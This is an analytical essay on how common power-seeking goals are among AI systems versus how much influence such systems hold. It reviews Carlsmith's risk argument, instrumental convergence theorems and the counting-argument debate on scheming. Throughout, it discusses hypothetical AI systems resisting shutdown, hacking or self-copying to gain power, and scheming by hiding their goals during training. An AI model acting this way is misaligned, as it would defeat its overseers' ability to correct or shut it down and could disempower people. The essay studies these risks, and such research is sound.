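# How common power-seeking goals are among AI systems, and how much influence the systems with such goals hold

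## Two different questions: how many AI systems seek power, and how much influence they hold

A power-seeking AI system is one whose goals lead it to try to gain or keep more power than its operators intend it to have. Such systems are central to one well-known argument about the dangers of advanced AI, in which people build very capable systems, some of those systems turn out to have goals their makers did not intend, and they try to get money, computing power or political influence. Assessing that argument requires estimating both how common power-seeking systems are among AI systems and how much influence over events they hold. Influence is rarely spread evenly, so the two numbers can differ greatly, and an estimate of one is a poor substitute for an estimate of the other.

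A system can have faulty goals without seeking power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report by a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a hypothetical AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. This may do a lot of harm in town B, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

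### Why power is useful for many goals

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps it achieve a final goal. For a traveller who wants to see New York, buying a plane ticket is an instrumental goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this distinction to make predictions about machines whose final goals nobody knows. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of what such a machine would do because of instrumental convergence. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of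 final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

He describes five kinds. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi has a reason to preserve itself, because it will calculate more of them if it goes on existing. It also has a reason to protect that goal, since a later version with a different goal would stop calculating. Better reasoning, better technology, and more energy, matter and computers would also help it calculate. All five reasons would still apply if its goal were to make paperclips.

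Bostrom says little about power in that paper, but later writers used the word to cover the items on his list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why it fits. An agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and resources, information and better thinking all increase what an agent can bring about. Carlsmith thinks power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. He suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one it prefers. He also cites a small experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned strategies that depended on getting control of the blocks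 and ramps. Carlsmith concedes that it is unclear how much planning the agents were doing.

None of this establishes how many AI systems seek power. Bostrom sometimes refers to "many" intelligent agents and sometimes to "almost any", and he attaches conditions. An agent that can't easily acquire resources may gain too little from them to justify the effort, and one that arrives after its competitors may find no resources left. Researchers have also tried to prove that power helps with most possible goals, but such a proof wouldn't show what fraction of the systems people actually build seek power. Tarsney is broadly sympathetic and finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts how much it predicts, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

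Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He separates three claims that are easily confused: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This seems right as far as it goes. How many real systems seek power depends on what else they value, not only on how useful power is.

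### Large classes and influential systems

Suppose, though, that somebody did have a headcount. How much would it tell us?

If a school has one class of 90 pupils and nine classes of 10, a tenth of its classes are large, but half of its 180 pupils are in a large class. The average class size also depends on whether we average over classes, which gives 18, or over pupils, which gives 50.

In *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, Feld and Grofman (1977) examined 737 classes taught at the State University of New York at Stony Brook in the spring of 1974. The mean class size was 40.5, but the mean class size that students experienced was 147. In the music department, the two figures were 55 and 659. Both figures are correct because averaging over classes counts each class once, whereas averaging over students counts a class of 300 three hundred times. Feld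 and Grofman showed that the average over students is higher whenever class sizes vary, and that the gap widens as they vary more.

The same comparison can be made with AI systems in place of classes and influence in place of pupils. In this example, 10 of 1,000 systems are power-seeking, and each of the 10 has 99 times the influence of an ordinary system. If an ordinary system has one unit of influence, the 990 ordinary systems have 990 units in total. The 10 power-seeking systems have 99 units each, which also makes 990. So 1% of the systems hold half the influence.

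Three terms describe the example:

- *Prevalence* is the fraction of a stated population of AI systems that are power-seeking. Here it is 1%.
- The *influence share* is the fraction of all the influence in that population that the power-seeking systems hold. Here it is 50%.
- The *influence ratio* is the average influence of a power-seeking system divided by the average influence of any other system. Here it is 99.

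A system's influence is how much it affects what happens. Possible measures include the computing power it runs on, the money it controls, and the number of decisive votes it casts. The choice of measure matters because the same 10 systems might use half of the computing power but control almost none of the money.

The 50% is a share of the influence that AI systems have, and people have influence as well. If AI systems together controlled a tenth of the world's money and the 10 power-seeking systems controlled half of that, they would control a twentieth of the world's money. The 50% is also the combined share of 10 separate systems, which may have different goals. Carlsmith allows that such systems might cooperate, but they might equally obstruct one another.

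### Carlsmith's six premises

The difference between the two quantities affects how one reads Carlsmith's version of the argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI, which is the best known. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith argues that the following premises may all come true by 2070. The percentages are the probabilities he gave in 2021, each assuming that the earlier premises hold.

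1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways after deployment than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems run into circumstances in which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
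5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the numbers gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He regards all these figures as unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

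None of the six premises requires that most AI systems seek power, and the fourth and fifth use the word "some". The third comes nearest, but it compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, which affects how many of each we should expect without fixing the proportion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also uses "some" when it restates the argument, in which "some" capable, misaligned systems (roughly, those whose goals are not the ones people intended) seek power.

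The fourth and fifth premises concern totals. The trillion dollars is the combined damage from all the systems involved, and "in aggregate" covers one dominant system as well as thousands of lesser ones. Carlsmith says explicitly that either would do, and points out that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single person or institution rules the world. The argument therefore needs a claim about how much influence the systems hold. Ten systems could make the fifth premise true if each held enough influence, while 900 out of 1,000 might not if each held very little.

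Prevalence still matters in his reasoning. He describes the human position as tenuous if basically all of the most capable APS systems seek power in unintended ways and those systems also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. The first half of that condition requires a very high prevalence, but only among the most capable systems, and the second half is about influence. Both halves could be true even if a census of every AI system in use found a low prevalence.

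Thorstad argues that the case for disempowerment must show that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. This seems broader than the premises require. Such a widespread tendency would be good evidence for the fourth premise, and Carlsmith does rely on evidence of this kind, but a narrower tendency could suffice in a large population. Thorstad notes that "precious few" people seek control over all of humanity, but a few might be enough if they were in a position to get it. His criticism does have force against anyone who weakens "most systems" to "some systems" and assumes the argument is unaffected. The fewer power-seeking systems there are, the more influence each must hold for the fifth premise to be true, and anyone making the weaker claim has to explain where that influence would come from.

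### Two opposite mistakes

Even a tiny number of power-seeking AI systems could pose an extreme danger. Suppose a regulator tests all 1,000 systems in the example and correctly reports that 99% of them do not seek power. That figure would be the same whether the other 10 answered routine customer queries or ran the country's largest data centres. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) mentions scenarios in which a few misaligned AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broad human-level abilities or better) rapidly invent and deploy powerful new technologies.

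If only a few AI systems seek power, they will not necessarily get it, even eventually. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* leans some way toward assuming that they will. It argues that highly intelligent agents should be very effective at achieving their goals, and that deploying power-seeking AGIs is an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify how they would gain power. That is defensible as advice about what to deploy, but a forecast would also have to account for the obstacles such systems would meet. Carlsmith expects these to include better monitoring and other AI systems working on the human side. A laboratory that catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, though a system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of machines would be much harder to remove.

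He assigned 40% to the fifth premise on the assumption that power-seeking systems had already done more than $1 trillion of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Even then, he thought it more likely than not that they would stop short of disempowering humanity.

The result in the example of 1,000 systems depended on the assumed influence ratio of 99, and the fact that a system seeks power doesn't imply any particular ratio. If the 10 systems each had the same influence as any other system, they would together hold 1% of the total. If their operators distrusted them and limited each to a tenth of an ordinary system's influence, they would hold about 0.1%.

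## What is being counted: possible goals, trained models, copies or runs

The example of 1,000 systems included a list of systems to test, but claims about how many AIs seek power usually don't. Somebody who thinks most AIs would seek power might mean most of the goals an AI could conceivably have, most of the goals that training is likely to produce, most of the models that companies have trained, most of the copies of those models now running, or most runs, where a run is one copy's work on one task. "Most AIs" has no definite meaning until the speaker chooses a population, and the choice can change the answer enormously.

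### One set of facts, several prevalences

Suppose ten models are in use and one of them, model A, is power-seeking. Companies run 1,000 copies of these models, and 600 are copies of A that share its goals. Each copy of A works on one long task a day, while each of the other 400 copies handles 20 short ones. That makes 600 runs of A a day and 8,000 runs of the other models. A has no opportunity to gain power in most tasks, so it tries to in only six of its 600 runs. Suppose also that if the developers trained each of the ten models from scratch another 100 times, 50 of the 1,000 resulting models would be power-seeking.

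| What we count | Power-seeking | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of repeated training | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Trained models | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Running copies | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Runs by a power-seeking copy | 600 | 8,600 | 7% |
| Runs in which a copy tries to gain power | 6 | 8,600 | 0.07% |

All five figures are correct. A developer deciding whether to train another model would want a figure like the 5%, and a company deciding how many of its running copies to distrust would want the 60%. The 0.07% measures behaviour rather than goals. The copies of A have power-seeking goals even when they don't act on them, and tasks with more opportunities to seek power would raise the figure without any change in the model.

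The influence share doesn't depend on the unit in this way. If every copy has equal influence, A holds 60% of the influence whether we count copies or models. If we count copies, the prevalence is 60% and the influence ratio is 1. If we count models, the prevalence is only 10%, but the ratio is 13.5, because A has 600 copies and the other models average about 44 each. Combining the 10% from a study of models with the ratio of 1 from a study of copies would give a share of 10% instead of 60%.

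The table has no row for possible goals because facts about ten models can't show what fraction of all possible goals would favour power. Researchers have tried to calculate that fraction mathematically.

### Shuffling rewards in a small world

The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They imagine an agent that moves among a fixed number of states and collects a reward in each state it visits. A reward function lists what each state is worth to the agent, so it represents the agent's final goals. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

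In their small example, the agent starts with three possible moves. It can shut down permanently. It can enter a room on the right with two states, where it can stay in either state or move between them. Or it can enter a room on the left, which also has two states, but where it can stay in only one of them and must leave the other after one step. Once in a room, it can't get out.

Thorstad gives the shutdown state a reward of 3, the two states on the left 2 each and the two on the right 1 each. An agent with these rewards shuts itself down, but if we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it goes right instead. There are 30 ways to arrange these five numbers over the five states. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward would go right in 12 of them, go left in 9 and shut down in 6, with ties in the other 3. It shuts down only if the 3 is on the shutdown state, whereas the room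 on the right has two states where the 3 could be. The agent goes left a little less often than right because it can collect the reward in one of the left room's states only every other step.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward that the best policy collects from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted because the agent can't control where it already is. A reward counts γ times as much for each step it is delayed, where γ is between 0 and 1. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in the right-hand room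 has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The state on the left where the agent can stay has a power between those two values, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

Those figures depend on the assumed spread of rewards. If we were sure that the agent valued only being shut down, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a more general result, which holds for any starting beliefs about the agent's rewards. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. If one position offers a copy of all the options that another offers, at least as many shufflings give the first position more power than the second as give it less. Similarly, they prove that moving towards the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller, provided the agent can't reach either set by some other move.

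"Most" therefore allows an even split here. The theorems also concern agents that always act optimally, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend them to the policies that real systems learn. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Randomly generated utility functions

Tarsney wanted a result that didn't assume an agent adds up rewards step by step. His agents face a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

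To represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, he treats its utility function as randomly generated, subject to three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, so that no outcome starts out favoured. No region of possible utility functions may have zero probability. The agent must, with probability 1, prefer some outcomes to others.

At any point in the tree, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. More power means a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways. He then considers a random agent choosing between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. He calls a power relation weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the more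 powerful position, and absolutely convergent if it chooses that position with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

| Power relation | What the more powerful position offers | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other's lotteries and some more | Strictly convergent |
| Interiority | All the other's lotteries, with room to shift the probabilities a little in every direction | Absolutely convergent |
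| Permuted inclusion | All the other's lotteries after some outcomes trade places, and some more | Weakly convergent |
| Permuted interiority | All the other's lotteries after some outcomes trade places, with room to shift in every direction | Strictly convergent |

Inclusion favours power because an agent with extra lotteries can always ignore them. Some agents gain from the extra lotteries, and the rest are indifferent and choose at random. Tarsney thinks survival roughly fits this pattern, since a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery that it could usually have had by staying alive and doing nothing. Interiority gives a stronger result because any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can shift a little probability towards the ones it prefers. Money or computing power might let an agent do this whatever its goals, though he admits that the example is somewhat idealised.

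Permuted inclusion does not guarantee that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful option. Suppose one option gives a 1/2 chance of outcome X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. The other option lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One gives X a 1/3 chance and Y a 1/2 chance, the other gives X a 1/6 chance and Y a 2/3 chance, and both give Z a 1/6 chance. Swapping X and Y turns the first option's lottery into one of the second option's, so the second option counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers X to Y will take the first option and an agent that prefers Y to X will take the second, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

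Real choices seldom satisfy inclusion or interiority, as Tarsney acknowledges, because most options close off something that others leave open. He also proves that no scale can both rank every pair of positions by power and predict what most agents would choose.

An agent might have to choose between two options that affect which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one can guarantee itself a utility of 1 with the first option, but gets an expected utility of 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants exactly one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option most agents choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's three conditions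 allow either kind to make up nearly the whole population. So even with a precise definition of power, predicting what most agents choose requires knowing something about their goals. Tarsney thinks ignorance of those goals matters less when near-absolute power is within reach.

In these theorems, an agent can also have power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that the group will accept whatever any one of them suggests, so each has complete power over the toppings. Likewise, a system that prefers to stay switched on, and whose operators want it on, isn't seeking more power than they intend. A large share of goals could therefore favour keeping options open even if few of them favoured taking control from people.

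### From possible goals to actual agents

Thorstad thinks the theorems fall well short of supporting the argument that AI agents would disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more options, so we can't tell whether an agent is dangerous from its preference for options. The theorem about shutdown supports, at most, a later step in the argument, that agents already determined to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. It doesn't show that agents would try to disempower anybody.

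He also tries to show that the count is unreliable. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it only does harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, and the same theorem implies that going to Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering a room. For example, suppose exactly one state has any reward, and each state is equally likely to be that one. In the original world, with four states in the rooms and one for shutdown, the agent shuts down in one case out of five. If Dreamland has 96 states, the agent goes there in 96 cases out of 100.

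If that conclusion is right, we could easily make AI agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but if it is right, the number of states no longer matters, and so it hardly matters that shutdown is only one state. This seems a good objection to counting states. It doesn't affect the more ordinary point that an agent usually can't achieve its goals while switched off, but that point depends on what the goals are.

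His other main objection, which he calls motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Those four numbers can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them his first choice would be a crime. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that three-quarters of people brought up as he was would be criminals.

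This is right about what a permutation can show, because the proportion of shufflings is not the proportion of agents that anyone has built. But the analogy with his own upbringing also assumes that training will instil decent values in AI systems about as reliably as upbringing did in him. As evidence that language models understand morality, he reports telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The response was that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research. This shows that the model can identify the right answer, but not whether a system would act on that answer when it got in the way of its other goals.

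In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow raises a related doubt about treating goals as random. He suggests that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. He sets this doubt aside to see what would follow if the desires of a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, were random. He finds that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

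This seems to conflict with Tarsney's results, but the two philosophers allow agents to care about different things. Gallow lets Sia care about which act brings about an outcome, so finishing a calculation on borrowed computers and finishing it on stolen ones are different outcomes to her. No act then offers all the outcomes that another does, so inclusion no longer applies. Gallow's assumption seems closer to real agents, many of which might care how they get what they want.

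Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards having more choices later. If she can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, and each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait four times out of five. But this isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose she can choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. All else equal, her random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. Gallow also points out that one act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

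### Whether training picks goals at random

Many people worried about AI would accept that training doesn't pick goals at random, but still think that counting possible goals gives some evidence about what training will produce. Carlsmith makes an argument of this kind about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own ends later. A huge range of long-term goals could motivate a system to scheme, whereas a system that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Other things equal, then, we might expect training to produce a schemer. He puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, that scheming deserves to be taken seriously because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up doing it.

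Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe an experiment in which researchers used 992 examples to train a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the vast majority of functions that get all 992 examples right get nearly all the other sums wrong. If training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly have memorised the examples and failed on new sums, but it learned to generalise.

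In another cited experiment, researchers deliberately trained bad networks, which did almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these were close neighbours of the good networks that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training avoids bad solutions even though they are plentiful and close to the good ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with an old puzzle, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the two ends of the chord at random, 1/2 if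 we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The puzzle has no single right answer until somebody specifies how to draw the chord, and similarly, "a random AI goal" means little until somebody specifies how AIs get their goals.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that they had counted the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many more settings of the parameters produce a simple function than a complicated one. If we count settings instead of functions, the count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but the result then depends mostly on how much more weight simple functions get. Another commenter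 objected that if some possibilities are far more probable than others, it isn't clear what we learn from how many there are. Researchers also don't understand the relation between parameters and goals well enough to carry out the count.

In a test case from the same discussion, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Training had produced the wrong goal, as a counting argument would suggest, but putting the coin somewhere else in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Another commenter answered that this remedy might not work on scheming, because a capable enough system could give the right response in every episode, whatever it wanted, and more varied episodes would then do little to reveal its goals. That seems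 to be the strongest reason for treating scheming differently from ordinary failures to generalise, but it assumes that the system already has unwanted long-term goals and the ability to hide them.

Carlsmith replied with an analogy about guessing where a man called Bob went to eat. If you knew nothing about his tastes, you would give some weight to how many restaurants of each kind there were. Even if a similar count had misled you about Bob's leisure activities, you wouldn't have much reason to abandon it for restaurants unless you had something better. This is a fair defence of a rough guess made in ignorance, but we know something about how companies train AI. Belrose points out that developers are trying hard to make their systems aligned, and that people produced nearly all the data the systems learn from. These facts make it hard to defend treating all goals as equally likely, though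 they don't guarantee good goals.

The post *counting arguments in ai safety* makes a comparison with biology. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs because it wasn't sampling sequences at random. One of the post's critics accepted that the likelihood of getting a friendly AI depends almost entirely on how training changes the odds. In the critic's made-up example, the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly is practically zero for random networks, about 20% once the network has learned from human data, and perhaps 50% after further training. These figures are not reliable, but they show how one person can consistently believe that nearly all possible AIs are dangerous and that half of those we train would be safe.

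Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The meaning of this figure also depends on what is being counted. If it is the chance that scheming will ever arise in any system, it is very reassuring. If it is the chance for each model, we should expect about one schemer among 1,000 independently trained models.

### How much comfort there is in "precious few"

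Thorstad's remark that "precious few" people seek control over humanity is about how common such people are, and leaves open how much influence they hold. If one person in a million sought it, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and a dozen of them might be running governments.

The remark is also about people, and Thorstad explains it partly by saying that most of us find the prospect of world domination unappealing. AI systems will share that distaste only if their training gives it to them, so the desire for such control could be more or less common among them than among people. If the rate were also one in a million for AI models, and the world had only ten independently trained models, the chance that at least one of them had the desire would be about 1 in 100,000. But if model A alone had it, 60% of running copies would want control of humanity.

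Thorstad's opponents can't answer him just by saying that a few power-seeking systems would be enough, because they still need to give a reason to expect any. Counting possible goals doesn't provide that reason. Cases in which training has produced unintended goals are more relevant, and Thorstad accepts that there are many. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these cases involve very simple systems and that none involves a goal close to the kind that would lead an agent to disempower humanity. The examples still make it more plausible that a capable system could end up with a goal its developers didn't intend, but we would have to study capable systems to learn whether one would seek power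 over people to achieve such a goal.

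## How to compute the influence share from prevalence

Suppose an auditor knows what fraction of the AI systems in a chosen population seek power. To compute the share of influence that the power-seeking systems hold, the auditor needs only one more number, the influence ratio.

Let p be the prevalence, r the influence ratio and s the influence share. In a population of N systems, let an ordinary system have m units of influence on average. The pN power-seeking systems then have rm units each on average, or pN × rm in total, and the other (1 − p)N systems have (1 − p)N × m. When we divide the power-seeking systems' influence by the total, N and m cancel:

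s = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

In the example of 1,000 systems, p was 0.01 and r was 99, so s is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99), or one half.

The relation is simpler in odds, which compare a part with the rest instead of with the whole. A prevalence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the power-seeking systems' influence by everyone else's gives

s / (1 − s) = r × p / (1 − p)

So the odds of influence are the odds of prevalence multiplied by the influence ratio. Bayes' rule, applied to a single system, has the same form. When we counted models, model A's odds of prevalence were 1 to 9 and its influence ratio was 13.5, so its odds of influence were 1.5 to 1, or a 60% share.

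Power-seeking systems hold half the influence when r = (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 9 for a prevalence of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The table gives the influence share for other ratios.

| Prevalence | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

If power-seeking systems become ten times rarer but each has ten times as much influence relative to the others, their share of influence barely changes. A small share is roughly p times r, but this approximation fails for larger shares. For example, it would give 1,000% for a prevalence of 10% and a ratio of 100.

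If the ratio is below 1, power-seeking systems hold a smaller share of the influence than their share of all systems. If 90% of systems sought power, but their operators limited each of them to a tenth of an ordinary system's influence, the odds would be 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the power-seeking systems would hold 47% of the influence.

The table also shows that a precise prevalence is of little use if the ratio is uncertain. If we know that 1% of systems seek power, but only that the ratio is between 10 and 1,000, the share could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. When the ratio is uncertain, we should work out the share for each possible ratio and then average the shares, rather than put the average ratio into the formula. For example, if the ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 199 at the same prevalence, the share is equally likely to be 1% or 67%, so the average share is 34%. Putting the average ratio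 of 100 into the formula would give about 50%.

The ratio is an average over systems, so it doesn't show how influence is divided among the power-seeking ones. In the example, the 10 power-seeking systems had 99 units each. If one of them had 981 units and the other nine had 1 unit each, the total would still be 990 and the ratio still 99, but a single system would hold almost half of all the influence.

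### A rule for traits that come in degrees

The formula sorts systems into two groups, but some systems may seek power more strongly, or in more situations, than others. A more general rule covers these cases. Give each system a score x for the trait and a weight w for its influence. The plain average of x counts every system once, and the influence-weighted average counts each system in proportion to its influence. Then

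influence-weighted average of x = plain average of x + Cov(w, x) / average of w

Cov(w, x) is the covariance of influence and the trait. It equals the average of the product wx minus the product of the averages of w and x. It is positive when systems with more influence tend to score higher on the trait.

The rule follows from the definitions. The influence-weighted average of x is the average of wx divided by the average of w. If we subtract the plain average of x and put both terms over the average of w, the numerator is the covariance of w and x.

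In the simple case, power-seeking systems score 1 and all others score 0. The plain average score is then the prevalence, and the weighted average is the influence share. In the example of 1,000 systems, the average influence is 1,980 / 1,000 = 1.98, and the average of wx is 990 / 1,000 = 0.99. The covariance is 0.99 − 1.98 × 0.01 = 0.9702, and dividing it by the average influence of 1.98 gives 0.49. Adding the prevalence of 0.01 gives an influence share of 0.50, as before.

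Suppose four systems score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8 on a graded measure of power-seeking and have 1, 1, 2 and 6 units of influence. Their plain average score is 0.25. The covariance between score and influence is 0.675 and the average influence is 2.5, so the influence-weighted average is 0.25 + 0.675/2.5 = 0.52. An auditor who reported the plain average would give about half the influence-weighted figure.

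The same rule applies to the school with one class of 90 pupils and nine classes of 10. Class size is both the trait and the weight, so their covariance is the variance of class size, which is 576. The average class size is 18, so the average over pupils is 18 + 576/18 = 50.

### Size bias and the Price equation

Statisticians call the class-size effect size bias. In *Size bias for one and all*, Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013) define the size-biased version of a quantity by multiplying the probability of each value by the value itself, then dividing by the average so that the probabilities still add up to 1. They begin with a familiar puzzle about buses. If buses come at completely random times, an hour apart on average, somebody who turns up at an arbitrary moment will wait an hour on average, rather than the half hour one might expect. An arbitrary moment is more likely to fall in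 a long gap than in a short one, and the gap it falls in lasts two hours on average. The person arrives, on average, in the middle of that gap.

Size bias can also enter a survey unnoticed. An earlier draft of the paper, *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010), gives the example of a surveyor who dials random residential numbers and asks how many telephone lines the household has. Households with several lines are more likely to be called, and those with none can't be reached. Rao (1984) traces the concern to the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1934 work on how the method of finding cases affects estimates of how common they are.

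An auditor of AI systems could make the same mistake. If she picks random hours of computing time and tests whichever system was running, she will test busy systems more often than idle ones. The fraction of her tests that find a power-seeking system will then estimate the share of computing time used by such systems, not their prevalence.

Biologists know the covariance rule from the study of natural selection. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, showed that selection changes the frequency of a gene by the covariance between the number of offspring that individuals have and the gene's frequency in those individuals, divided by the average number of offspring. The number of offspring corresponds to influence here. Price also applied the rule to students whose chance of passing a course depends on their IQ. If taking the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, the same equation gives the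 difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish.

The full Price equation has another term, for changes in the trait itself between parents and offspring. That term is zero here, because counting a system in proportion to its influence doesn't alter its goals. Nor do the two averages have to come from different times. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, notes that the equation can describe the difference between any two suitably matched collections. In this case, they are the same AI systems, weighted equally in one collection and by influence in the other. (How shares change over time is a separate matter.)

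Gardner also answers an objection that applies equally to the share formula. Some critics say that the Price equation is correct but empty, like a footballer's claim that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this would be vital information for a child learning the game, though he agrees that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing without further assumptions. Likewise, the share formula alone can't be used to predict whether power-seeking systems will be influential, because that depends on r, which has to be estimated from evidence. If the only way to find r were to measure s first, the formula would add nothing. It is useful when evidence about p and r comes from different sources, such as tests of how systems behave and records of what they control. It is also useful for checking claims. For example, anyone who thinks that one system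 in 1,000 seeks power, and that such systems will hold most of the influence, must also think that r is above 999.

### Unequal influence is not enough

Influence is always very unequal, and a few companies, people or computer systems usually have most of it. This inequality alone gives no reason to expect such a ratio, because the covariance depends on which systems have the influence. If influence is unrelated to goals, we should expect no covariance, however unequal the influence is. Arratia and colleagues prove the general result that if two quantities are independent, weighting by one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged.

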